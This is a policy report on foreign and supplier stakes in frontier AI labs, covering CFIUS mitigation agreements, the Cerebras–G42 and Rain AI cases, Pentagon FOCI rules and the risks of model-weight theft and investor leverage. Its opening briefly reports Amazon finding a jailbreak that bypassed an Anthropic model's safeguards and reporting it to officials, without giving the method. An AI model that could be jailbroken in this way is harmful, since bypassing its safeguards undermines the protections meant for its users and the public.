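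Amazon did not confirm to Reuters that it had spoken to the government about Anthropic. Its spokesperson said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that Amazon didn't share details of those discussions. This implies that governments usually approach Amazon, but in both detailed accounts Amazon raised the matter itself.

Anthropic said in a blog post that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose her as the reviewer, but dozens of security executives made a similar argument in an open letter. But a person familiar with the government's thinking told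 Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and fixed it or paused access.

The order and Amazon's investment are well documented, but the conversations linking them are not. Amazon's warning wasn't the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the list they had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China.

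Critics of Amazon point to its rivalry with Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who said Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy" because the two build competing models. Amazon also owned part of another AI company, and Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, thought a setback for the leading lab would not hurt Amazon much. Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic make rivalry a less convincing explanation. Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, and the Miami Herald reported that Anthropic had committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. A long ban on Anthropic's best models would have endangered both that profit and that spending.

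On this evidence, the episode looks more like security reporting than investor influence. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw first, and nothing published suggests that it used its consultation rights or threatened to withhold money or computers. It didn't need to own shares to find the jailbreak in a public model, and five other companies apparently reached senior officials too. But the reporting was somewhat unusual. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal remedy is to tell the developer and let it patch the flaw, whereas Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, also took the matter to a cabinet member within two days of the model's release. Herrera and Nolan consider it unclear whether he expected export controls to follow, though he almost certainly knew how strained Anthropic's relations with the administration were.

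### Votes and supply compared

At the offer price, about 5% of Anthropic's general vote costs roughly $100 billion. Anthropic has committed far more than that to its suppliers, roughly $900 billion over many years according to Zinner, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed its shares, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales. Its commitments to suppliers are about three and a half times the total of those two sums.

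Anthropic's bills give its suppliers little leverage for now, because it has enough cash to pay them. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the November sales, and with the proceeds it could cover that year's payments more than three times over. Late delivery is a more serious threat, because Anthropic couldn't quickly replace a data centre that a supplier failed to deliver. A supplier that fell behind could delay the training of a new model, which is more than a shareholder with 5% of the vote could do. In May, Anthropic announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, each comparable to the output of several nuclear reactors.

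That leverage has limits. Anthropic can play its suppliers off against one another to some extent, as OpenAI could once Microsoft had loosened its exclusivity. Suppliers also depend on Anthropic. If Amazon cut it off, it would risk losing a $100 billion customer and reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic. A supplier is more likely to get its way in smaller matters, such as which chips a lab uses or when a model becomes available on a rival's cloud.

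Foreign companies can have the same kind of leverage without coming under CFIUS review, because an ordinary supply contract isn't an investment. For example, production problems at Taiwan's TSMC could delay Anthropic's computing power even if TSMC owned no Anthropic shares. Foreign investors can also fund the infrastructure instead of the lab. In January 2025, OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a new company that would build its data centres with an initial $100 billion. Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the first equity investors. CFIUS could review a foreign stake in a data-centre company if the stake met its usual tests, but it would assess that company's business and the investor's rights there. Those rights need not include any say in the lab that uses the computers.

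## What conditions can the US government attach to a foreign stake?

CFIUS can let a foreign investor keep the profits from a stake while removing most of the power that comes with it. It uses mitigation agreements, which the investor and the American company sign with one or more government agencies. An agreement can specify who joins the company's board, what information the investor may receive and who votes the investor's shares.

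In 2025, CFIUS adopted such measures for 25 notices, about 12% of the total. In 15 of these cases, it cleared the deal with an agreement. Other cases involved interim measures during a review, presidential orders or deals the parties had abandoned. An abandoned deal may still need conditions, because an investor that has bought the shares can keep its access to the company until it sells them. At the end of the year, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions across all industries. It publishes a list of the measures it uses but does not name the companies that accepted them.

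### Measures that change who governs

If a Gulf state's fund wants 15% of a lab's votes, a board seat and regular briefings on its research, the mildest condition is a limit on what the fund can learn. An agreement can forbid the lab to share trade secrets or technical information, restrict communication between the lab and the fund, and require approval before the fund's foreign staff visit. The fund's board member might then see the accounts but no papers on training methods or model weights.

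A security committee goes further by taking some decisions away from the full board. Its members are typically American directors or officers whom the government has accepted. They would decide who can enter the lab's secure sites and use its internal systems, and the fund's director would have no say. CFIUS can also require a government-approved security officer, director or board observer. The observer can watch how the board handles the foreign investor.

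In a voting trust, a foreign investor transfers legal title in its shares to trustees, who vote them. Under a proxy agreement, the investor keeps the title but gives the votes to proxy holders. In both cases the investor still receives any dividends and the proceeds if the shares are sold. Kirkland & Ellis notes that CFIUS named proxy agreements for the first time in its report for 2025, and sees this as a sign that the committee will sometimes separate ownership from control instead of seeking to block a deal.

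These devices would change little at Anthropic or OpenAI, where outside shareholders can't decide who sits on the board, and limits on what information investors can get would matter more.

CFIUS can also require the investor to get its approval before gaining any further shares or rights. Without that condition, a fund could accept a passive stake, wait for clearance and then negotiate for an observer seat. Other measures bind the company more than the investor. Some agreements require the company to guarantee supply to the US government for a set period, or to consult officials before making certain business decisions. A supply guarantee might oblige a lab to keep a model available to federal agencies when it would rather withdraw it.

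A 2% foreign stake gives the government a weak basis for controlling when a lab releases a model, because the conditions must address security risks that arise from the deal. The lab can also refuse the foreign money and raise the same sum elsewhere, an option that a company being sold outright may lack.

### How the government enforces an agreement

The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each agreement signed since 2019. The company usually has to train its staff, report regularly and disclose suspected violations. Many agreements provide for outside auditors or monitors. During site visits, officials interview executives and ordinary employees, inspect records and check that the restrictions on buildings and computer systems work.

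CFIUS made 40 such visits in 2025, down from 79 the year before. The 40 visits were enough to check about one agreement in six. Kirkland & Ellis attributes the fall mainly to lapses in government funding rather than a change of policy. Labs would be difficult to inspect even with more visits, because access logs don't record a training technique explained in conversation.

A company that breaks an agreement risks a fine and, for the most serious breaches, the loss of safe harbour. CFIUS can also seek a court injunction or require the company to file its future deals for up to five years. A rule that took effect in December 2024 raised the maximum fine for a breach from $250,000 to $5 million, or to the value of the deal or the investor's stake if either is higher. The older rule also allowed fines up to the value of the deal. In 2024, CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile,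 the phone company controlled by Deutsche Telekom, for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

The report for 2025 lists no comparable penalty. CFIUS did formally find that parties in two cases had failed to make a mandatory filing, and it was still investigating other possible failures that companies had disclosed themselves.

### Did non-voting shares settle the Cerebras case?

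The best-documented AI case concerns Cerebras, a Californian company that designs very large AI chips and now supplies computing power to OpenAI. In May 2024, G42, which co-founded the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, agreed to buy 22.9 million Cerebras shares for $335 million, which would have given it roughly 14% of the company, excluding staff options. G42 was also Cerebras's main customer, providing more than 80% of its revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

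Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of the purchase in July 2024. In September they switched G42's shares to a non-voting class with otherwise identical rights. Cerebras then argued that the purchase no longer needed review, and CNBC reported that the change had prompted the companies to withdraw their notice.

But withdrawal needs the committee's consent, and the case stayed open for another six months. Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) cited five people familiar with the matter, who said the review was delaying Cerebras's stock-market listing. American officials were worried about G42's links to China.

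According to a later prospectus (Cerebras, 2026), the companies agreed in principle to two more concessions in early 2025. G42 would leave the existing share agreement and, if it went ahead with the investment, sign a new one for non-voting shares. The companies would also remove the price and volume commitments from their accompanying commercial agreement. Based on these promises, CFIUS let them withdraw the notice on 27 March 2025. Four days later, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee.

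A permitted withdrawal is not a clearance and gives no safe harbour, although several news reports called this one a clearance. The purchase had not closed by the contract's deadline of 15 April, and the companies later ended the whole arrangement, including G42's option to buy more shares at a discount. The shares G42 gave up would have been worth about $2 billion at the price investors paid in early 2026.

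Removing the votes may have been necessary, but it did not resolve the review alone. CFIUS agreed to the withdrawal only after the companies had also promised to loosen their commercial ties. The committee would have had reason to fear those ties, since a customer responsible for most of a company's revenue has influence even without votes.

G42 did return as a shareholder. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported in December that G42 was no longer listed as an investor. That same month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant to buy 1.86 million non-voting shares at a fixed price. G42 used it in January 2026 and got about 1% of the company for less than $19,000. Cerebras valued the warrant at $152 million and treats it as a discount on G42's purchases. A passive stake like this would normally be outside CFIUS's reach.

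Other Cerebras shares linked to Abu Dhabi do carry votes. Funds connected to the New York firm Alpha Wave held 6.5% of the votes in spring 2026. About two-thirds of their shares belong to a fund whose general partner is a joint venture with Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. That fund bought $45 million of voting shares in September 2024, the same month that G42's planned shares became non-voting. Either CFIUS had no objection to this investor or it never examined the purchase.

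### Rain AI and the forced sale

In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a Californian start-up designing chips modelled on the brain. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought them.

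Rain had links to OpenAI. Sam Altman had personally invested in Rain, and *Wired* reported that OpenAI had signed a non-binding letter in 2019 about buying $51 million of Rain's chips.

The public knows much less about this case than about Cerebras, because Rain never published a prospectus and CFIUS doesn't discuss its cases. There is no official public account of the risk CFIUS identified or of any milder conditions it considered. No presidential order was necessary, so Rain does not appear on the list of eleven blocked deals. An investor that expects the President to rule against it will often sell without an order, and CFIUS counts arrangements for "voluntary abandonment or divestiture" as mitigation measures.

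The Rain case also shows that a small deal can draw a severe response. The entire funding round was worth less than a tenth of G42's planned purchase, yet Prosperity7 had to give up its stake after it had invested. G42 and Cerebras had filed in advance and could still renegotiate.

### The government's own share in U.S. Steel

Most agreements restrict the foreign investor, but the U.S. Steel agreement also gave the government rights in the American company. Japan's Nippon Steel completed its purchase in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion, after President Trump reopened the case. In return, U.S. Steel issued the government a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets it veto certain decisions.

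U.S. Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, transfer production or jobs abroad, cut the $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised, or close certain plants. The government can also appoint one independent director. After President Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments will decide whether to give consent.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that U.S. Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the President would use his veto under the golden share.

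A similar share in a frontier lab could require the government's consent for training models abroad or moving the headquarters. But the government obtained these terms because Nippon was buying all of U.S. Steel and needed its approval to complete the deal. The government would have far less bargaining power over a fund buying 1% of a lab. Kirkland & Ellis also warns against treating the case as a template, given the lawsuits, the public dispute and the change of president halfway through. Some of the terms, such as the one covering the company's name, are hard to connect to any national security risk from a Japanese owner.

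### The Pentagon's separate rules for classified work

A lab that wants classified contracts has to satisfy the Pentagon's rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). These rules apply whether or not CFIUS has reviewed an investment. They cover a company if a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to influence its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on classified contracts.

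The company must first obtain a facility clearance to handle secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most of these cases, asks about foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and customers. Companies have long had to report on its standard form any foreigner with 5% or more of any class of shares. The questions on debt and revenue go beyond CFIUS's test for minority stakes, and could apply to a company in the position Cerebras was in with G42.

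If the agency finds foreign influence, the remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board formally excludes the investor from classified matters |
| Board seat but no effective control | Security control agreement | The investor keeps its seat; cleared American directors oversee security |
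| Effective control | Special security agreement | The same safeguards, with limits on access to the most sensitive secrets |
| Effective control, with full access to secrets needed | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared American citizens exercise the investor's votes |

Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner normally keeps a say in only a few major events, such as a merger, the sale of the business or bankruptcy. The proxy holders run everything else without instructions from the owner.

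If the OpenAI company that SoftBank part-owns sought a clearance, it would have to report SoftBank's stake of about 13%, which is well above the 5% reporting level. But SoftBank can't elect any directors, so the government might require only a board resolution. GIC's stake of about 1.4% in Anthropic is probably too small to report on this ground, unless it makes up 5% of some class of shares.

FOCI rules are weaker than CFIUS's powers in that the Pentagon can't use them to make an investor sell. It can suspend or withdraw the company's clearance, and the company must then choose between the investor and the classified work. The rules are stronger in that a cleared company must report significant changes in its foreign ties for as long as it holds the clearance, whereas CFIUS examines a particular deal. Congress voted in 2019 to extend FOCI checks to unclassified defence contracts above $5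 million, except those for most commercial products and services.

### How the Trump administration sorts investors

The conditions an investor faces depend partly on its home country and its ties to China. In February 2025, President Trump issued a memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, directing CFIUS to make investment easier for allies and harder for China and other "foreign adversaries". Its central condition, quoted in HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), is that favoured investors should "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries".

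The policy welcomes passive investment from every country if the investor gets no votes, board rights or access to technology. It also criticises open-ended mitigation agreements and prefers specific tasks with an end date. The policy does not amend the law, and CFIUS applied measures to the same number of notices in 2025 as in 2024. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls the policy an "overlay" on the existing rules and warns that some Chinese-linked deals in strategic sectors may no longer be commercially practical.

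The policy promised a fast track for investors from friendlier countries. The Treasury announced a pilot in May 2025 and asked for public comment on a permanent Known Investor Program in February 2026. Participants would answer detailed questions about their owners, managers and business ties before they had a deal to file.

The proposed criteria for the Known Investor Program don't formally name eligible countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). An investor would need to have made at least three separate filings in the past three years, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*, and expect to file again. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026) also lists a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries through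 owners, managers, staff and suppliers. The Treasury Department intends to make independence from adversaries "a central part" of the program.

The filing requirement would favour established funds that regularly buy stakes with some influence. A fund that had always stayed passive, and so never needed to file, might not qualify. MGX, founded in 2024, may have had little time to build a record. The test of ties to China could also be a problem for Singapore's GIC and Temasek, which have invested heavily there, though it isn't clear how much such holdings would count against a fund.

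The program was still being designed as of September 2026, according to Kirkland & Ellis. Once it starts, CFIUS will still be able to review a known investor's minority stakes, unlike an excepted investor's. CFIUS will also keep its usual deadlines and its power to impose conditions.

The fast track has also raised questions about favouritism. In a February 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the UAE had lobbied directly for the fast track. They also asked whether CFIUS had examined a UAE-backed fund's reported agreement to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. Two executives who held positions at G42 reportedly received seats on World Liberty's five-member board. The senators relied on press reports and offered no evidence that the purchase had affected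 a CFIUS decision.

### What the counts by country can't show

The only regular public data on who files with CFIUS are its counts by home country. These are the notices from the four countries whose state funds have invested most visibly in the labs:

| Home of the investor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 21 | 18 | 61 |
| Singapore | 19 | 14 | 10 | 43 |
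| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Qatar | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The UAE's 61 notices may represent fewer deals, because refiled notices are counted again. Not all of the notices concern AI. CFIUS places 42 of them in a category that combines finance, information and services, where a frontier lab would appear alongside insurers and engineering firms. The table also leaves out short-form declarations, and Singaporean investors filed 13 of those in 2025.

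Nor can readers tell from the counts how CFIUS treated each country's investors. CFIUS doesn't publish approvals, conditions or abandoned deals by nationality, so a high number could mean that a country's funds are under suspicion, or that they invest often and file carefully. The counts also exclude stakes that nobody reported to CFIUS, including any that Chinese investors bought in SpaceX through chains of funds.

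The full list includes no notice from Oman in any of the three years, although the Oman Investment Authority joined xAI's funding round in December 2024. The fund may have submitted a declaration instead, or filed through a company based elsewhere. If it did neither, it bought into a frontier lab without any CFIUS filing, which the law allows if the stake carried no special rights.

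## Do foreign stakes create security or influence risks?

No public record shows a foreign shareholder obtaining secrets from a frontier lab or making a lab reverse a decision. SoftBank came fairly close to the latter in 2025, when it made OpenAI's corporate restructuring a condition for up to $20 billion of a planned investment in the company.

This record is more reassuring about foreign influence than about the theft of secrets. Staff messages, boardroom disputes and contract terms have leaked from the labs, so a shareholder who overruled a lab on something important would struggle to hide it. But a lab may never notice that someone has copied its files, and CFIUS would keep any such discovery confidential.

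### Threat, vulnerability and consequence at a lab

CFIUS assesses the threat an investor poses, the vulnerability of the business and the consequence of any harm. For a state fund, the threat depends mostly on its government. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI advances for their own security purposes. It listed "investment schemes" among the methods competitors had used, along with research collaborations, insiders and hacking.

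Theft from any frontier lab could have severe consequences. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the Chinese Communist Party could quickly adapt stolen model weights for its own ends. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a think-tank paper from May 2026, estimates that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Stolen weights could close that gap for one model, but stolen training methods might be more valuable because they would also help the thief build the next one.

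Vulnerability varies most from one investment to another. Owning shares doesn't give anyone access to a lab's files, so a fund that pays $15 billion for shares without special rights may pose less risk than one that pays $50 million and gets regular research briefings. An investor could do harm in five ways, and CFIUS's powers work much better against some than others.

### Technical information

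An investor can learn a lab's secrets through an observer seat, a contractual right to reports or the inspection large investors make before buying. The investor's government can then request that information or order the investor to hand it over. The best evidence that investment can transfer know-how comes from American companies. The FTC found that some cloud companies had access to their partners' models and that engineers worked inside the partner company. No comparable evidence exists for a foreign fund, whose staff would also need enough expertise to know what to ask for.

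The simplest way to block this channel is to give the investor no information rights. A mitigation agreement can make that promise binding.

The October 2024 memorandum directed CFIUS to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give a foreigner access to private information about AI training techniques, algorithmic improvements or hardware advances. It also covered "critical technical artifacts", meaning items that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a powerful AI system, and any other private insight into building one.

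That instruction could not bring more deals under review, but it could affect how CFIUS reviewed deals already within its jurisdiction. For example, if an observer seat came under review only because of the lab's user data, the memorandum still directed CFIUS to ask what the observer might learn about training.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the old memorandum and its associated guidance. The new one doesn't mention CFIUS or foreign investors. The practical effect is probably small, because the law still requires CFIUS to assess risk and it can still ask the same questions. The Biden memorandum also presented its instruction as building on a 2022 executive order about CFIUS, which the new memorandum does not change.

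A written list of AI secrets would be most useful to officials who are new to the subject. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that fewer experienced career staff are handling a busy caseload. The same small group of national security officials also runs newer programmes, including controls on American investment abroad and on connected cars.

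### Formal votes

A shareholder with enough votes could replace directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive or change the policy on releasing models. Voting is the weakest of the five channels at Anthropic and OpenAI, because outside shareholders can't choose most of Anthropic's board or any of OpenAI's. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk's votes similarly limit outside shareholders' influence over the board.

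Those charters block influence through votes before CFIUS has to, and CFIUS's control test is a backup if they fail. Neither does much to limit an investor whose influence doesn't depend on votes.

### The investor's next cheque

A lab that expects to raise money again has a reason to keep its current investors happy, even if they never threaten it. If a large shareholder declined to join the next round, other investors would wonder why, and the lab might have to sell its shares at a lower price.

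SoftBank made this pressure explicit in its agreement with OpenAI. According to SoftBank's announcement, the $40 billion round it agreed to lead in March 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI met that deadline.

OpenAI had announced the plan months before SoftBank set the condition. But the condition made abandoning the plan far more expensive, at a time when former employees and state attorneys general were raising objections. In May, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, and SoftBank went ahead with the investment anyway. The episode shows that a foreign investor tied money to a lab's decision about its own governance, but not that the money changed the decision. CFIUS would have had little reason to object, because the condition posed no obvious threat to American security.

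Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same pressure from the lab's side in a July 2025 Slack message telling staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *WIRED* obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it. Amodei accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

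In the text *WIRED* published, Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and said that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He acknowledged that the prospect of further investment in later rounds could give these investors some soft power, making their other requests harder to resist. He proposed seeking purely financial investment and refusing any other requests.

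The Decoder contrasts the message with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic had reportedly refused Saudi money in 2024 on security grounds. In the message, Amodei abandoned any general objection to enriching authoritarian governments, though he didn't withdraw his argument about democracies.

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's later conduct fits the message. It took money from Abu Dhabi's MGX and apparently from Qatar's state fund, and nothing published suggests that either received a board seat or technical access. But Amodei's promise to hold firm is hard to check, because refusing a request would leave no public trace, and quietly granting one might not either. The amounts the Gulf funds invested are also secret, so outsiders can't tell how badly Anthropic needed their money.

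CFIUS can't do much about influence that comes from a lab's hope of future investment, since that hope isn't a right attached to shares. Having other sources of money is a better defence. Anthropic can raise money through its stock-market listing, and its large cash reserves make it easier to refuse any single fund. A lab that was short of cash or had fallen behind its rivals would have less freedom to refuse.

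### Bargains over data centres

A Gulf government can offer a lab money, land and cheap electricity, and ask for a data centre on its territory in return. That data centre may create more risk than any shares the government holds in the lab. If the lab runs its best model there, the weights sit on machines in a country whose government controls the police, the power supply and perhaps the company that runs the building.

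OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi is the best evidence that investment in a lab and the location of its data centres can go together. MGX bought into OpenAI in October 2024. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, which the local technology group G42, a co-founder of MGX, would build. Neither side has published a term that made the investment depend on the data centre, and OpenAI had other reasons to want the capacity.

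MGX also finances data centres alongside companies with their own interests in the labs. The Cipher Brief's *To Beat China, America Must Balance AI Innovation with National Security* describes Nvidia and xAI joining an infrastructure partnership that MGX had formed with Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners. MGX can therefore deal with xAI as both a shareholder and a funder of infrastructure.

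Amodei also wrote in his message that Anthropic had pushed for a ban on large data centres in the Middle East because, without a common rule, each lab would gain an advantage by making more concessions than its rivals. This is a stronger argument for government action than the fear that a particular fund is hostile, because a lab that refuses a bad bargain can't stop a competitor from accepting it.

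CFIUS has little power over these bargains, because an American lab that builds or rents a data centre abroad isn't selling part of an American business. New construction inside the United States also largely falls outside the committee's powers, though Dechert notes that President Trump's investment policy calls for considering wider authority over such "greenfield" projects.

Export licences for advanced chips are a more direct control, because Washington can set security conditions before the chips leave the country. Technical protections could also help, and IAPS recommends more research on tamper-resistant hardware and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. If those protections were good enough, a data centre's owner would not be able to read the model weights on its machines.

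### Passage to a third country

The investor's government may be friendly to the United States but pass technology to a government that isn't. This is the main worry about G42. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote in the letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that American intelligence had long warned that G42 might have provided technology to help China's military. They also cited a report that G42's chief executive had worked with Chinese engineers on a messaging app that served as a surveillance tool.

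These allegations are serious, though the intelligence behind the first is not public. They concern G42's earlier dealings and don't show that anything from an American lab reached China through a shareholder. G42 has since said it sold its Chinese investments.

A rival government can also invest through a company that looks American. Canyon Bridge, a firm registered in Delaware with offices in Silicon Valley, offered $1.3 billion for the chip maker Lattice Semiconductor in 2016. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), China's State Council was the only source of the money. Canyon Bridge first planned to avoid review by relying on its American registration, but Lattice helped persuade it to file. President Trump blocked the purchase in 2017.

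The Canyon Bridge case is good evidence that a state will hide that it is funding an investment. But Canyon Bridge wanted to buy the whole company, so someone was bound to ask where the $1.3 billion came from. A lab selling shares to hundreds of investors may not ask where the money for a $20 million stake came from.

CFIUS can refuse investors with close ties to China or require them to cut those ties. Export rules can also forbid a buyer from sending controlled technology on to another country. But officials in Washington can inspect an American company far more easily than a fund's offices in Abu Dhabi, so the safest course is to keep the technology from reaching the investor.

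### Are the reviewers impartial?

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He reportedly backed the purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. The buyer agreed to pay about $500 million in January 2025, four days before President Trump took office. Warren and Kim cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that the deal sent $187 million to Trump family companies.

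In their February 2026 letter, the senators asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to determine whether the purchase needed a review and, if so, to conduct an "unbiased investigation". They wrote that CFIUS did not appear to have reviewed the deal or known about it. Their security concern was the personal data World Liberty says it collects, including crypto wallet addresses and the locations of users' devices. They also asked whether Bessent had discussed any review with the President.

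The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* quotes company spokesman David Wachsman as saying that Trump had no role in the deal. A White House spokeswoman said there were no conflicts of interest because the President's assets were in a trust that his children manage. The trust keeps him from running the company, but he knows what his family owns and who bought into it.

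Several months after the purchase, the Trump administration gave the UAE access to advanced American AI chips. Warren called this corruption. Wachsman called any claim of a connection "100% false", and the White House also denied one. The timing doesn't show that the purchase led to the chip access, because the administration had diplomatic and commercial reasons to sell chips to the UAE.

The Cerebras case is some evidence that Sheikh Tahnoon's reported World Liberty deal did not buy G42 much special treatment at CFIUS. The committee was still holding out for concessions from G42 about ten weeks after the deal.

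No evidence shows that CFIUS has favoured an investor in a frontier lab, but the system would make favouritism hard to detect. The committee works in secret, the President can dismiss its chairman at will, and courts can't review the President's findings. The final decision about MGX's holdings in the labs could fall to a president whose family has sold a large stake to the fund's associates. Doubts about the committee's independence go beyond this deal. The trade publication MLex titled its review of 2025 *CFIUS politicization, state CFIUS copycats foreshadow 2026*.

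### The case for small passive stakes

Supporters of foreign investment argue that a small shareholder without special rights can't do much harm, because it gets the same information as other shareholders and can't dismiss anyone. They also argue that the labs need very large sums and that a rival will take any money the labs refuse. Current American policy is largely in line with this view, and Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* includes openness to such stakes in its summary of that policy.

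Reviewing every such stake would also have a drawback, because a lab might lose a good investor over a review that would have found nothing. *CFIUS and America First Investment* (Heifetz and Grotto, 2025) includes deals that investors never attempt among the costs of the review system.

Critics answer that a passive fund may ask for an observer seat later, when the lab needs more money. CFIUS can review the new right, but the parties often do not have to report it, so review is the strongest safeguard when an earlier agreement requires the investor to seek approval.

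The claim about rivals is only partly convincing. Anthropic reportedly turned away Saudi money in 2024, and xAI later accepted Saudi investment. Anthropic would have lost an advantage to a competitor, but the capital stayed in an American lab. The claim would be a stronger national security argument if refused investors funded Chinese labs instead, and the known Gulf investments don't show that.

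### The case that money is leverage

A second group thinks foreign stakes can create risks even without votes or board seats. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that Gulf state investments are "not purely commercial" and that Washington now solicits oil money, even though it created CFIUS partly out of fear of it. A state fund can wait years for a financial return while its government gains access to technology, chips and officials.

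On this view, a lab's executives anticipate what a major investor wants and may avoid a public position or a contract that would offend it. The investor doesn't have to make a demand, and CFIUS has no suspicious clause to find. Amodei's message is the best evidence for this position, since he had good reason to play the problem down but described it to his own staff anyway.

An investor may keep its leverage after it has paid, because labs keep coming back for more money. Otherwise it would lose that leverage, since it can't easily take its money out and will lose if the lab does badly. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is for Anthropic now, after a public offering that drew in many new shareholders. It still applies to a private lab that has promised to buy far more computing power than it can pay for from its revenue.

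American investors and suppliers can use money in the same way, and Amazon and Google probably have more influence over Anthropic than any Gulf fund does. Foreign influence can still be harmful, because a foreign government may want surveillance tools or silence about its human rights record, whereas an American cloud company may want a lab to favour its chips. The harm depends on the request, so it is hard to write a general rule about dependence.

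### The case that theft matters more

The third position is that the US government is focusing on the wrong route to a lab's secrets. A foreign intelligence service can hack the company, recruit an employee or send enormous numbers of questions to its public models. It doesn't need to buy 2% of the shares and expose itself to investigation by American officials.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the strongest version of the claim: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated." This is a judgement of likelihood, and it doesn't identify ownership as the means of penetration. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* highlights models that labs use internally before release. Stealing one could give a thief capabilities that aren't yet on sale.

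The best-documented case of AI technology theft involved an insider. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had access to the files through his job, so the theft didn't require a foreign shareholder.

Two other methods don't require a break-in, and a ban on foreign shareholders would not stop them. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. NSPM-11 names "malicious distillation attacks" as a threat. The other is buying training data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that American firms are selling it to Chinese labs.

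Regulators have begun to write rules that apply regardless of who owns a company. PYMNTS's *AI Expands the National Security Rulebook for Tech* cites as examples the Commerce Department's controls on technology supply chains and the Justice Department's programme on sensitive data, both of which can restrict American companies' dealings with certain foreigners.

One objection to the third position is that ownership can make theft easier, for example if a shareholder learns which employees or systems are worth targeting. Supporters can reply that good internal security would stop that attack whether the information came from a shareholder or a former employee. The third position is therefore convincing about protecting secrets, but it does little to address influence, because better internal security doesn't reduce the leverage an investor gains from the prospect of further funding or from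 negotiations over a data centre.

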